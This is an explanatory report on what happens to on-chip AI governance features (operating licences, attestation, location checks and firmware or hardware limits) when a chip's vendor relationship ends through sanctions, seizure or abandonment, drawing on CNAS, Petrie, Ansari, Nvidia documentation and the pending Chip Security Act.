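# What happens to on-chip governance features when the vendor relationship breaks down

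## What are on-chip governance features, and what do they need from the vendor?

On-chip governance features are existing or proposed functions of artificial intelligence (AI) chips that report a chip's location or use, or restrict its use, to enforce rules such as export controls, national regulations or a future treaty. Some of the underlying technology already ships in commercial chips for ordinary security purposes, but most of the governance uses are still proposals.

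Nearly all on-chip governance features rely on a working relationship between the chip and its vendor, the company that designs and supports the chip and holds the keys that sign its firmware and licences. That relationship can break down if sanctions forbid the vendor to serve a customer, a hostile party takes the hardware, or the vendor drops the product or goes out of business. How a feature behaves afterwards depends largely on what the vendor had been providing.

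### Chips, firmware and keys

An AI chip is a processor that performs very large numbers of simple arithmetic operations at once. Training and running an AI model consist mostly of these operations. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer. Data centres link thousands of AI chips together.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its speed, its power draw and its communication with other chips. The vendor can replace firmware after the sale, but not the chip's circuits. The chip therefore uses digital signatures to distinguish the vendor's firmware from anyone else's. The vendor uses a secret number, the signing key, to compute a signature for each firmware file. The chip holds a matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. If anyone alters the file, the check fails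 and the chip will not load it.

The check is only as trustworthy as the hardware root of trust that performs it, a small block of circuitry and permanent code that runs first when the chip powers up. The root of trust holds the vendor's public key, or a fingerprint of it, in memory that nobody can rewrite, and it hands control only to firmware with a valid signature. In many designs it also holds a private key unique to that chip, which lets the chip sign statements about itself.

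Because the public key is permanent, whoever holds the signing key decides what the chip can run for the rest of its life. If the holder stops signing, nobody else can get new code to run on the chip unless they find a flaw in its signature check.

### Why governments want controls that last after the sale

An ordinary export control applies when goods are sold or shipped. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since September 2022, and smuggling followed. *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (Fortune, 2025) cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report on an "underground network" that moved Nvidia chips into China, including chips from third-party sellers in Singapore. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged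 to a Senate committee in December 2026 that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Samar Ansari, a computer engineer at the University of Chester, argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) that the controls depend on conditions they do not themselves create. They assume that somebody can verify who uses a chip, and for what, after the sale, and can detect diversion through third countries. They also assume that restricted parties cannot get equivalent computing power by renting it from cloud services or pooling weaker chips. Ansari presents hardware features as one way to fill this gap.

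The first broad statement of that idea was *Secure, Governable Chips*, published in January 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. It proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would check that the chip's firmware and software were valid and up to date and, where a rule required one, that the chip had a current operating licence. If either check failed, the module would block the chip from operating. Users would therefore have to install a patch once the vendor had fixed a flaw. With the module in place, the chip could also send signed reports about what it was running, and the user could limit these to the facts a regulator needed.

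CNAS presented the scheme as an alternative to both blunt export bans and secret back doors, and proposed building it in stages. At first, firmware updates would deliver early licences to chips bound for places with a high risk of diversion. Later chips would show lasting evidence of tampering, and eventually chips would resist it. The scheme would also need a way to track who owns the chips and some form of inspection.

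The requirement that firmware be up to date is hard to meet, because a chip cannot detect on its own whether a newer version exists. Either someone has to notify the chip, or the old version needs an expiry date. The CNAS design therefore depends on the vendor for both licences and updates.

### Four families of feature

**Operating licences.** An operating licence is a signed permission that a chip checks for itself and needs to keep running. It may expire on a set date or after a set amount of computation. When it is close to expiring, the issuer, who could be the vendor or a regulator, decides whether to send another. Some writers call this offline licensing because the chip can check the licence without a network connection. Such a licence fails closed, meaning that a chip that loses contact with the issuer stops or slows once its current licence expires.

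In **remote attestation**, the chip signs a statement about its identity and software, and a distant party checks it. According to CNAS, Google does this with chips in its own data centres to confirm that nobody has compromised them. **Location verification** gives rough evidence of where the chip is. The chip replies to a message from a server at a known site, and because no signal travels faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. A round trip of 10 milliseconds over optical fibre means that the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres. These features provide evidence but can't stop anything by themselves, so they fail open, meaning that the chip keeps running if it loses contact.

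**Firmware-based limits.** Firmware can cap a chip's speed, restrict how many chips work together or block certain kinds of work. The vendor can tighten, loosen or repair these limits by releasing new signed firmware. If contact with the vendor ends, the chip keeps running under the limits set by the last release, as long as nobody bypasses the signature check.

**Limits fixed in the hardware.** The vendor can also build the limit in at the factory, for instance with a narrower connection between chips or with fuses, which are tiny elements that the factory sets permanently. Such a limit needs no later contact with the vendor. But it can't be changed, so if the designers chose the wrong threshold or the rule changes, every chip already sold keeps the old limit.

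### What the vendor supplies

Five things can flow from the vendor to a chip after the sale, and the families differ in which of them they need.

| Vendor's input | Operating licences | Attestation and location | Firmware-based limits | Limits in hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh licences | Yes, at every renewal | No | No | No |
| Signed updates | Yes, to fix flaws; in the CNAS design, also to keep running | Yes, to fix flaws | Yes, to fix or change the limit | No |
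| Data for checking attestations | Only if the issuer checks the chip before renewing | Yes | No | No |
| A server that receives reports | Only if renewal depends on reported use | Yes | No | No |
| Parts and repair | For the chip itself, and to license a replacement | For the chip itself, and to register a replacement | For the chip itself | For the chip itself |

To check an attestation, a verifier needs a certificate that ties the chip's key to the vendor, a list of the values that genuine firmware should produce, and a list of keys that the vendor no longer trusts. Certificates and firmware values for existing chips stay useful for years, but the list of distrusted keys needs frequent updates. Without a fresh copy, a verifier cannot tell if somebody has extracted a chip's key and is using it to sign false statements.

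Someone other than the vendor could supply some of these inputs. A regulator could issue licences, as CNAS suggested, and a third party could run the servers that measure location. Firmware updates are harder to hand over, because only the holder of the signing key can produce them. No family of features needs spare parts to enforce its rule, but every chip eventually fails, so without repairs the stock of working chips shrinks, whatever feature they carry.

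### Three kinds of break

A break is the point after which the vendor will not, cannot or is not allowed to support a product already in use. The three kinds of break differ in who is hostile, how much warning people get and whether contact could resume.

In a cut-off, a government legally bars the vendor from providing service, even if vendor and customer both want to continue. The customer often has some warning, because legislatures debate bills in public and many agencies publish rules before they take effect, but a sanctions listing can take effect the day it is announced. Contact can resume if the government lifts the ban or grants an exception. A cut-off can also be partial. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress on chipmaking equipment, originally would have banned servicing restricted machines in China. Faisal reported that after negotiations, the bill would instead require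 companies such as the Dutch manufacturer ASML to ask for American permission.

In a seizure, a hostile party takes the hardware. The vendor may get no warning, and the new holder has plenty of time and a strong motive to defeat the feature. However, the vendor is still in business and usually free to act against the chip by refusing the next licence or declaring the chip's key untrustworthy. Contact resumes only if the holder returns the hardware or chooses to connect it.

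A vendor can abandon a product without hostility on any side, by closing, selling the product line or ending support. Customers often learn the date in advance, though a bankruptcy can be sudden. Service rarely resumes unless a successor acquires the signing keys. The keys are also a separate problem, because a failed company may lose them, sell them or let them leak.

The same feature can succeed in one kind of breakdown and fail in another. An expiring licence works as intended on a seized chip, but on an abandoned chip it shuts down a customer who broke no rule. Smuggled chips don't fit neatly into one kind of breakdown. As in a cut-off, the law forbids the vendor to serve them from the moment they are diverted, but their holders have much the same motives as someone who has seized chips.

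### What exists in December 2026

CNAS judged in 2024 that much of the required technology was already on the market. Chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia had many of the necessary parts, and some commercial products used hardware operating licences. But it warned that most commercial versions were not designed to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the chip. It estimated that closing this gap would take leading firms 18 months to four years of technical work.

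Ansari's more detailed taxonomy, from April 2026, rates 20 hardware-level mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist in production systems or as functional prototypes. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible in theory but have no working prototype, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones. Where published views differed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating.

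The monitoring methods that score well are mostly outside the chip. Cloud companies' billing records, their usage data and coarse monitoring of a data centre's power consumption can all be used now. Software that recognises AI training from patterns of power and network use has reached 95% accuracy across ten model designs with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested it against people who disguise their work. Identity checks on cloud customers could be deployed in the near term. All of these methods depend on a cloud company or a power meter, so they would mostly keep working after a break with the chip's vendor. They offer little help with a chip that has been moved to an undeclared building.

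On-chip metering, where the chip counts its own arithmetic operations, is in the "requires R&D" group. A licence for a fixed amount of computation needs a trustworthy counter, and Ansari describes three ways to build one. Designers could scatter thousands of small security blocks across the chip, which gives redundancy but leaves each block physically exposed. They could instead put a separate guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure and would slow the chip by an unknown amount. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters already in Nvidia's H100. Ansari considers this the weakest against a determined opponent, because those counters were designed for debugging and firmware can access them. A limit built on them would be no more secure than the firmware lock that protects it.

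Ansari also places hardware-embedded enforcement among the least mature mechanisms, along with cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model. Ansari repeats the CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds another four years before enough chips in use would carry the features. These estimates assume that chip firms have decided to do the work, so the years since 2024 count only if firms have been doing it.

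Nvidia has rejected remote disabling, saying in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips*, 2025). Location reporting is further along. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their locations from response times and telemetry, the data that servers send back about their condition and use (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026).

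Of the four families, signed firmware and factory-set limits are established practice, and attestation and location reports are in commercial use. Operating licences that enforce a government's rule on AI chips remain a proposal.

Ansari recommends tamper evidence over absolute tamper-proofing, by analogy with the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency, and CNAS considers it potentially sufficient where occasional inspections are possible. Evidence of tampering is useful only if someone inspects the chips. Nobody will inspect them after a seizure, and after a cut-off the inspectors may lose access along with the repair staff.

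### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act is the most advanced attempt to write such features into American law. The original bill gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification on controlled chips (Office of Representative Huizenga, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). A revised version cleared committee by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Rehman dates the House Foreign Affairs Committee's version to March 2026 (*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026).

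Industry opposed the bill, although Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers, that the tracking was technically doable, according to an *MIT Technology Review* story relayed by Newsroom America in November 2026. The White House also opposed the bill when Semafor reported on it in August.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act sought to pass it through the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July the bill's Senate managers planned to include the Chip Security Act and two companion bills, according to *Tech* (2026), a news item from the Office of Senator Banks. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) described this as his first signal of support. Faisal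 described Scott's approval as the last one needed, because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the three bills.

The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on 8 December. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), an article about the bill by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, describes a cap on chip shipments to China, at half the volume shipped to end users in the United States, and mandatory refusal of licences for the most advanced chips. The article does not mention the Chip Security Act, so the best evidence that the Act is in the bill is the leaders' agreement of the week before. The bill had not yet become law.

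The fullest recent wording of the Act is in Representative Bill Huizenga's June amendment to the House defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), though the final wording may differ. The amendment would require the Secretary of Commerce to report to Congress on possible mechanisms within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 and issue a final rule within a year. From then on, any controlled data-centre chip would need a "chip security mechanism" when a company exports it or transfers it abroad. The mechanism would have to let people reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a destination of concern, meaning a country under an American arms embargo or any other country the Secretary adds.

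Acceptable mechanisms include periodic on-site audits, location checks by a trusted server, and anything else the Secretary finds convincing. They also include "attestations" in the everyday sense, where a company, typically one with American headquarters, confirms that all its chips are accounted for. To qualify under that option, an American company must keep continuous control over the chips' operation, repair and disposal, which a seizure would end.

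The amendment also states that nothing in the section directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area). The same applies to location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. The first rule addresses a fear raised by an earlier Senate version, which ordered a study of ways to modify the functioning of illicitly acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* treats that provision as a kill switch in effect.

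As worded, the kill-switch clause applies only to what the section compels the Secretary to do, so it is narrower than a ban. A neighbouring clause leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged. The June text also provides for further studies of methods to prevent tampering and unauthorised use, starting within two years, after which the Secretary could require enhanced mechanisms.

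Together, the two rules steer the Act towards mechanisms that fail open. A location check that needs no new hardware has to run in software or firmware, so in practice it relies on the vendor's signed updates. If the check stops working, the chip would keep running, though the final rule may require someone to notify the Commerce Department after a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

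## What happens when a chip can no longer renew its licence?

After the vendor relationship breaks down, an AI chip that needs an operating licence keeps running until its current licence runs out. How long that takes depends on the length of the licence, when it was last renewed and whether anyone has switched the chip off since.

Such licences are still only a proposal, so most of the evidence comes from published designs. Companies sell other products that check for a licence, and some of their documentation describes what customers lose when the check fails.

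### How a chip renews its licence

James Petrie, a researcher on hardware controls for AI, has published two of the most specific designs. In the later one, Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes the thousands of small, scattered security blocks that Ansari lists among the ways to meter a chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as addition or the routing of data, and performs it only while it has permission. A renewal takes four steps:

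1. The block generates a one-time random number, or nonce. The chip collects the nonces from its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, the party that decides who may use the chip. The chip's owner would probably carry the messages.
2. If the authoriser approves, it uses its secret key to sign a licence for that particular nonce.
3. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuitry. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance.
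4. Each operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops working.

The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice, because a licence signed for one nonce is not valid for the next. Petrie proposes 128-bit nonces, which are extremely unlikely to repeat by chance, even after trillions of licences.

The chip itself needs no network connection, since its owner can copy the nonces out and the licences in. The nonces come to about 10 kilobytes. Petrie acknowledges that copying the nonces out could worry the owners of isolated data centres, who may fear that other information could leave by the same route.

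Ten thousand blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100. Since a fault in any part of the chip spoils the computation, the chip is useful only while nearly all its blocks are working. Petrie also suggests mixing types of block, some with daily licences and some with monthly ones. If the vendor relationship broke down, such a chip would stop being useful when its shortest licences ran out.

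### The earlier firmware design

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) had already described a simpler version that needs no new circuits. Petrie estimated that chip companies could deliver it within a year, through a firmware update to chips with a few common security features. Nvidia's public documentation suggests that the H100 has them.

In this design, a licence is a small signed file. It names one chip, carries a serial number and grants a quantity of clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a processor's work. When the chip starts, its firmware looks in permanent memory for a licence with a valid signature, the right chip identity and a higher serial number than any the chip has used. If it finds one, it records the serial number, adds the cycles to the chip's allowance and lets the chip run normally. Otherwise it requests a licence, and the chip does no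 computing until one arrives.

Petrie's example licence grants 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. On a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, that lasts a little under seven days. Petrie chose cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. Counting cycles also avoids the need for a trustworthy calendar clock inside the chip.

The two designs differ in whether a chip can resume work after a power cut without a new licence. Both lose any unused allowance when the power goes off, but the firmware design would ideally let a chip store several unused licences, which survive a restart. In the main version of the 2025 design, each embedded block starts with no allowance when the power comes on and generates a new nonce, so licences stored in advance won't work. If someone seizes a rack of servers and unplugs it to move it, chips with the firmware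 design could restart on their stored licences, while chips with the embedded blocks would have no allowance.

The firmware design keeps the authoriser's public key in the firmware, so the vendor could replace it by signing a new release. The embedded design fixes the key in the circuitry, which protects it from tampering but means nobody can switch the chip to a new authoriser.

Existing chips may not have enough spare memory to record frequent renewals. The safest way to record a used licence is to set a permanent bit in the chip's fuse memory, and Petrie guesses that chips have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If a chip uses one bit per licence, 100 spare bits would cover a five-year life only if licences lasted at least 18 days on average, and 50 bits would require about 37 days. A chip without suitable memory could instead request new authorisation every time it starts, much as the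 later design does.

### Stopping or slowing

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a more general scheme, drawing on a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and others for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. The scheme has three parts: the licence, a meter that measures use and a throttle that acts when no valid licence is present. The meter could count running time, energy, arithmetic operations or data moved to and from memory. The throttle could reduce or remove one of the chip's abilities, or all of them.

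A chip could slow down when its licence expires instead of shutting down completely. If each chip ran at 1% of its normal speed, 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. That would be of little use for training a large model, but it could let an honest owner save work in progress and run diagnostic tests while waiting for a new licence.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes offline licensing as part of a "pause button" for AI training worldwide. Its possible penalties for exceeding an agreed limit on computing power include denying violators licences, firmware updates and vendor support. Denying updates could undermine the licence penalty, because the chip would also miss fixes to its licence check.

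### Why the chip needs permission to keep running

Petrie's 2025 design is a dead man's switch, a control that stops a machine unless someone keeps holding it, like the pedal in a train driver's cab. The chip stops when its licence isn't renewed, so the authoriser doesn't need to find it. Petrie rejects a chip that runs until it receives an "off" command, because no one can reliably send a command to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet. A thief or smuggler would create these conditions, and the chip would keep running.

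The disadvantage is that the chip stops whenever no new licence arrives, whether the authoriser has refused one, a cable has broken or the company that issued licences has closed.

For network outages, Petrie recommends licences that last long enough, for example several days, to restore contact by another route. Operators should also prepare emergency channels, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These measures would help in an accident, or in a cut-off that disrupted communications but left the authoriser willing and legally able to issue licences.

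Losing the signing keys would be much worse. Petrie writes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would be permanently disabled. To prevent this, Petrie proposes encrypted backups in several places, specialised key-storage devices and strict physical security. But a bankruptcy could have the same result without an attack, since backups help only if somebody still has the authority and the staff to use them.

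Someone other than the vendor could authorise licences. Petrie's 2024 paper argues that chip manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because refusing one could bring them bad publicity. A regulator would decide and sign, and the manufacturer might only distribute the licences through its existing servers. Owners of isolated chips could submit the chips' identity numbers by email or through a web page. Renewals could then continue even if the vendor left the market. Petrie also raises the possibility of requiring several regulators to sign each licence.

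CNAS proposed linking early operating licences to the terms of an export licence, the government's permission to ship the chip. If the government withdrew that permission, the chip's operating licence could end too, even if the vendor and customer were still on good terms.

### How quickly a fleet stops

A simple calculation shows how the length of a licence affects what happens after a break. Suppose that each licence lasts L days, that holders renew at the moment of expiry and that renewal dates are evenly staggered across the fleet. When renewals end, the time left on each chip's licence is somewhere between zero and L days, with every value equally common. A chip still has a licence t days later if it had more than t days left. The licensed share is therefore:

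**licensed share = 1 − t/L** (for t up to L, and zero afterwards)

The calculation assumes constant use and a lock that nobody defeats. The table compares licences of three lengths.

| | 7-day licences | 30-day licences | 90-day licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed 1 day after the break | 86% | 97% | 99% |
| Licensed after 3 days | 57% | 90% | 97% |
| Licensed after 7 days | 0% | 77% | 92% |
| Licensed after 30 days | 0% | 0% | 67% |
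| Licensed after 60 days | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Average running time left per chip | 3.5 days | 15 days | 45 days |

The average chip has half its licence term left. A hostile holder of 10,000 chips with 90-day licences would therefore get the equivalent of 45 days of computing by the full fleet, which could be enough for a substantial training run. With weekly licences, the holder would get three and a half days' worth.

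If the meter counts operations instead of time, an idle chip does not use up its allowance. The figures then represent days of full use, which the holder can spread over a longer period.

### The cost of an accidental outage

The same formula applies to an honest owner whose connection to the authoriser fails by accident. Each day of the outage, 1/L of the fleet stops. In a fleet of 10,000 chips, that is about 1,430 chips per day with 7-day licences, 333 with 30-day licences and 111 with 90-day licences. After three days, 43%, 10% and 3% of the fleet would be idle, respectively.

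The lost work grows faster than the outage, because chips that stopped on the first day are still idle on the second. Doubling the length of the outage quadruples the loss, as long as the outage lasts no more than L days, by which time every licence has expired. With 7-day licences, the fleet would lose about 6,400 chip-days (a chip-day is one day's work by one chip) in a three-day outage. With 90-day licences, it would lose 500. The actual loss could be greater, because a training job spread over thousands of chips may halt when only a few drop out.

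When holders renew only at expiry, halving the licence length L halves the time available to a hostile holder and doubles the burden on an honest one. O'Gara and colleagues note the same tension but don't quantify it. They say that smaller allowances mean more frequent renewals, which have both benefits and drawbacks for governance.

Early renewal improves this trade-off. If each owner renews a 7-day licence when seven days remain, every chip always has between seven and 14 days left, and an outage of less than a week stops no chips. After a hostile break, the average chip runs for 10.5 days and the last one stops after 14. Licences of 90 days renewed at expiry do worse on both counts, since a hostile holder gets 45 days on average and a week-long outage still stops 8% of an honest fleet. However, the shorter licences require many more renewals, and existing chips may lack the memory to record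 them.

### Renewals just before a break

Assuming that renewals are staggered favours the authoriser. If a holder expects a break and can renew every licence the day before, the whole fleet runs for L days and then stops all at the same time. The average running time doubles from L/2 to L, so chips with 30-day licences run for an average of 30 days instead of 15. If the chips can store extra licences, each extra licence lets its chip run for another L days.

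Stockpiling licences is most likely in a cut-off, which customers can often see coming. A thief usually has no chance to renew someone else's licences. Petrie recognises the danger and suggests that, before issuing more licences, the regulator could require a signed statement from the chip showing that it had used the earlier ones. An authoriser could also refuse early renewals while a ban was under discussion, but that would remove the reserve that protects honest owners from outages.

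### When a restart clears the allowance

Restarts shorten the time that chips keep working after the vendor relationship breaks down, because in the 2025 design a chip that then loses power stops for good, however much allowance it had left. If 2% of the chips restart each day because of faults, maintenance or power problems, 37% of chips with 30-day licences are still licensed after 15 days, compared with 50% if none restart. With 90-day licences, 20% are still licensed after 45 days, again compared with 50%. Restarts therefore offset part of the extra time that a long licence gives a hostile holder. Someone who seizes chips often has to unplug them to move them, so the chips may lose their allowance before they reach their destination.

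Honest owners also need a new licence for every chip after a data centre loses power, even if they renewed that morning, because each chip restarts at zero. A storm or an earthquake can cut power and communications together. Petrie's advice to issue licences that last for days does not help then, because the restart erases them. The owner would have to relicense the whole fleet at once through the emergency channels. Designers could give each chip a small allowance at start-up to cover the delay, but unlicensed users would receive it too.

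### Nvidia's licences for virtual GPUs

Nvidia already reduces the performance of some GPUs when they cannot obtain a licence, although it does so to collect payment. Its virtual-GPU software divides one GPU among several virtual machines, which are simulated computers running on the same physical server. Each virtual machine requests a licence from a licence server when it starts and returns the licence when it shuts down.

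*Licensing*, a page of Nvidia's product documentation, gives the current rules for virtual machines that do general computing. A machine that fails to get a licence at start-up runs at full capability for 20 minutes, then its computing performance drops to an idle level. A machine that had a licence but has lost contact with the licence server has seven days by default before its performance falls. In both cases, full capability returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid licence.

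An older version reduced performance in stages. According to Nvidia's *Virtual GPU Client Licensing User Guide* for version 16, after 20 minutes without a licence the software capped the frame rate at 15 frames per second and slowed programs that use CUDA, Nvidia's system for general computing on GPUs. After 24 hours the cap fell to three frames per second and CUDA stopped working, so a user could still see the screen but could no longer do any AI work on the GPU.

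These licences fail closed after a delay, and a restart affects them much as it does in Petrie's design. Under the current rules, a virtual machine that restarts during an outage would have 20 minutes left instead of the rest of its seven days.

Customers can also choose arrangements that depend much less on Nvidia. Those who run their own licence server can change the seven-day period, and its licence files remain valid for three years after download, according to Nvidia's notes on the server. If customers' download dates were evenly spread, the formula above implies that two-thirds of them would still have a valid file a year after Nvidia cut them off. Nvidia also lets machines without a network connection use a licence from a file stored on the machine.

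This flexibility suits a company that wants to keep its customers' systems running. In a governance scheme, though, the customers most likely to be cut off would have the strongest reason to choose the longest reserve. The authoriser would have to limit that choice, which would also make things harder for isolated data centres with legitimate reasons for staying offline.

A paying customer can also lose access because of a wrong clock. According to Nvidia's *NLS client fails to acquire a license*, a machine cannot get a licence if its clock and the server's differ by more than 10 minutes. A common cause is that one of them has not adjusted for the start or end of daylight saving time. Petrie's method of counting cycles would avoid this problem.

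The Nvidia example is good evidence of how a vendor balances enforcement against reliability, but weaker evidence of how well an operating licence would work after a seizure, because Nvidia enforces its licences through software on computers that the customer controls.

### Intel On Demand and Antbleed

O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand as a licensing system already deployed for commercial purposes. Intel built certain functions into its server processors but kept them locked until the customer bought a licence, which shows that a chip company can control parts of a processor after selling it. But these licences covered extra functions, whereas an operating licence controls whether the chip can do its main job. If an unlock is permanent, the customer keeps the functions it has bought when the vendor relationship ends, but can't buy more.

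The "Antbleed" affair involved an off command, the opposite of Petrie's approach. In April 2017 it became public that Bitcoin-mining machines made by the Chinese company Bitmain regularly contacted a company server, and would stop mining if they received a particular reply. If the server did not reply, the machines kept mining, so the check failed open. Bitmain described the check as an unfinished feature that would let owners shut down stolen machines, and released new firmware without it. The check could not have stopped a stolen machine that was kept offline.

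## What can attestation and location reports still show after contact ends?

Attestation and location reports provide evidence about a chip but cannot stop it, so when contact with the vendor ends, the chip keeps running and only the available evidence changes. A third party can still do much of an attestation check without the vendor, using files it saved beforehand. But information about which keys the vendor still trusts can go out of date within a day, and reports arrive only if the chip's holder is willing to send them.

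### How a GPU attests to its firmware

Nvidia built attestation into its data-centre GPUs for confidential computing, a set of security features that protect a customer's data from the company running the server. Before sending anything to a rented GPU, the customer can check that it is genuine and running approved firmware. Whoever does the checking is called the verifier. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a technical reference, lists the results that a verifier can return. The process works roughly as follows:

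1. At the factory, the GPU receives a private key and a certificate, a signed file that vouches for the matching public key. A chain of further certificates links it to a root certificate that Nvidia controls.
2. The verifier sends the GPU a nonce, so that nobody can pass off an old report as a new one.
3. The GPU measures its firmware by computing digests, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original. It puts the measurements and the nonce in a report and signs the report with its private key.
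4. The verifier checks the nonce, the signature and every certificate in the chain, including the expiry dates.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which are the measurements that genuine firmware should produce. Nvidia publishes one signed file of values for each version of the GPU's start-up firmware and one for each version of its driver, the software through which a computer controls the GPU.
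6. The verifier asks Nvidia whether it has revoked any of the certificates, meaning that it has withdrawn its trust in them before they expire.

Only the measuring and signing have to happen on the GPU. Anyone with the root certificate can check the signatures, and anyone with the right reference files can compare the measurements. The revocation check needs a live service, because Nvidia can change a certificate's revocation status at any time.

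Many customers rely entirely on Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service to check attestation reports. They can also run a verifier on their own machines, but according to Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, that verifier still gets reference values and revocation answers from Nvidia's cloud. Using another company's service may not remove the dependence either. Intel describes an arrangement in which its service works alongside Nvidia's, which checks the GPU against reference values that Nvidia stores.

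For isolated sites, Nvidia offers Trust Outpost, which keeps copies of the reference values and revocation data on the customer's premises. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* says access requires an agreement with the company. A cut-off could prevent Nvidia from renewing that agreement or updating the copies.

An authority could prepare its own archive of reference values. *NVIDIA endorsement distribution API*, a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (a standards body), shows how to download a file of these values from Nvidia's server with an ordinary web request, using a network card as the example. Taking over Nvidia's role in vouching for devices would be much harder. Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates for the roots of trust in its networking equipment.

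### What goes stale first

Revocation answers go out of date first. The example answer in Nvidia's *API Documentation* is dated 11 September 2024 and gives the next update as 24 hours later. A verifier can also include a nonce in its request to Nvidia and check that the answer contains it. A saved answer would fail that check because Nvidia signed it before the verifier chose the nonce.

If a verifier requires a current answer after the service stops, every chip fails within about a day, including those of honest owners. If it accepts the last answer it received, attestation continues but won't show whether a key was stolen later.

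The other files last longer:

| What the verifier holds | How long a copy is useful | What it loses afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revocation answer | One day in Nvidia's example | Warning that Nvidia no longer trusts a key or firmware version |
| Certificate of the server that signs revocation answers | Three years in the example, ending on 31 October 2026 | A valid way to authenticate new answers |
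| Reference values | Until the chip's firmware or driver changes, or the file's certificate expires | A way to recognise the software on the chip |
| The chip's own certificate chain | Until the first certificate in it expires | Accepted proof that the chip's key came from the vendor |

A vendor that is still operating routinely replaces these certificates. If the vendor has abandoned the product, they expire one by one, and attestation starts to fail even though nothing on the chip has changed. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells users to install a newer version if the certificate for their firmware or driver values has expired, and to find a replacement for the device if the GPU's own certificate has expired. Neither remedy is much help to a customer Nvidia can no longer serve.

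A verifier could ignore expiry dates, since the signatures remain mathematically valid, but it would then be accepting certificates for longer than the vendor promised to vouch for them.

A failed check also becomes harder to interpret. Some Nvidia GPUs can permanently switch off a faulty memory channel and keep working normally, but this repair changes the attestation measurements. According to Nvidia, driver versions before r550.127.05 do not recognise the repair as legitimate, so attestation can fail on a sound chip. The owner would normally install a newer driver, but may be unable to get one after a cut-off. A remote verifier would then see only a mismatch.

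Revocation can cause the same problem. If Nvidia revokes a driver or firmware version, the user must move to an unrevoked one, according to Nvidia's guide to its Python attestation tools. Suppose Nvidia finds a serious flaw a month after a cut-off, revokes the flawed version and releases a repaired one. Customers under the ban can't lawfully get the repair from Nvidia, so their chips fail attestation, as do any chips that somebody has tampered with.

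### Why a valid signature comes to mean less

A valid signature shows that whoever produced the report had the chip's private key, so it is good evidence about the chip only if the key has never left it. The longer a hostile holder has the hardware, the more chances they have to extract the key, and after contact ends the verifier may have no way of finding out whether this has happened. Researchers with physical access to current server hardware have undermined attestation on Intel and AMD processors, and both companies replied that their products are not designed to resist such attacks.

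The reference values also become outdated. They identify firmware that the vendor considered good when it published them. If someone later discovers a flaw in that firmware, an attacker could control a chip that still produces the right measurements. The chip's report would be genuine, but it no longer shows that the chip is behaving as the vendor intended.

How much this matters depends on the kind of break. After a seizure, the vendor can revoke the stolen chips' keys, so verifiers elsewhere will reject their reports. The holder can still use the chips but can't pass them off as legitimate. After a cut-off, the vendor may keep its revocation service open to verifiers in other countries. After an abandonment, nobody maintains the revocation list.

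### What delay-based location needs

Location verification adds a measurement of time to the signed reply. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre and has to go out and back, so:

**maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds**

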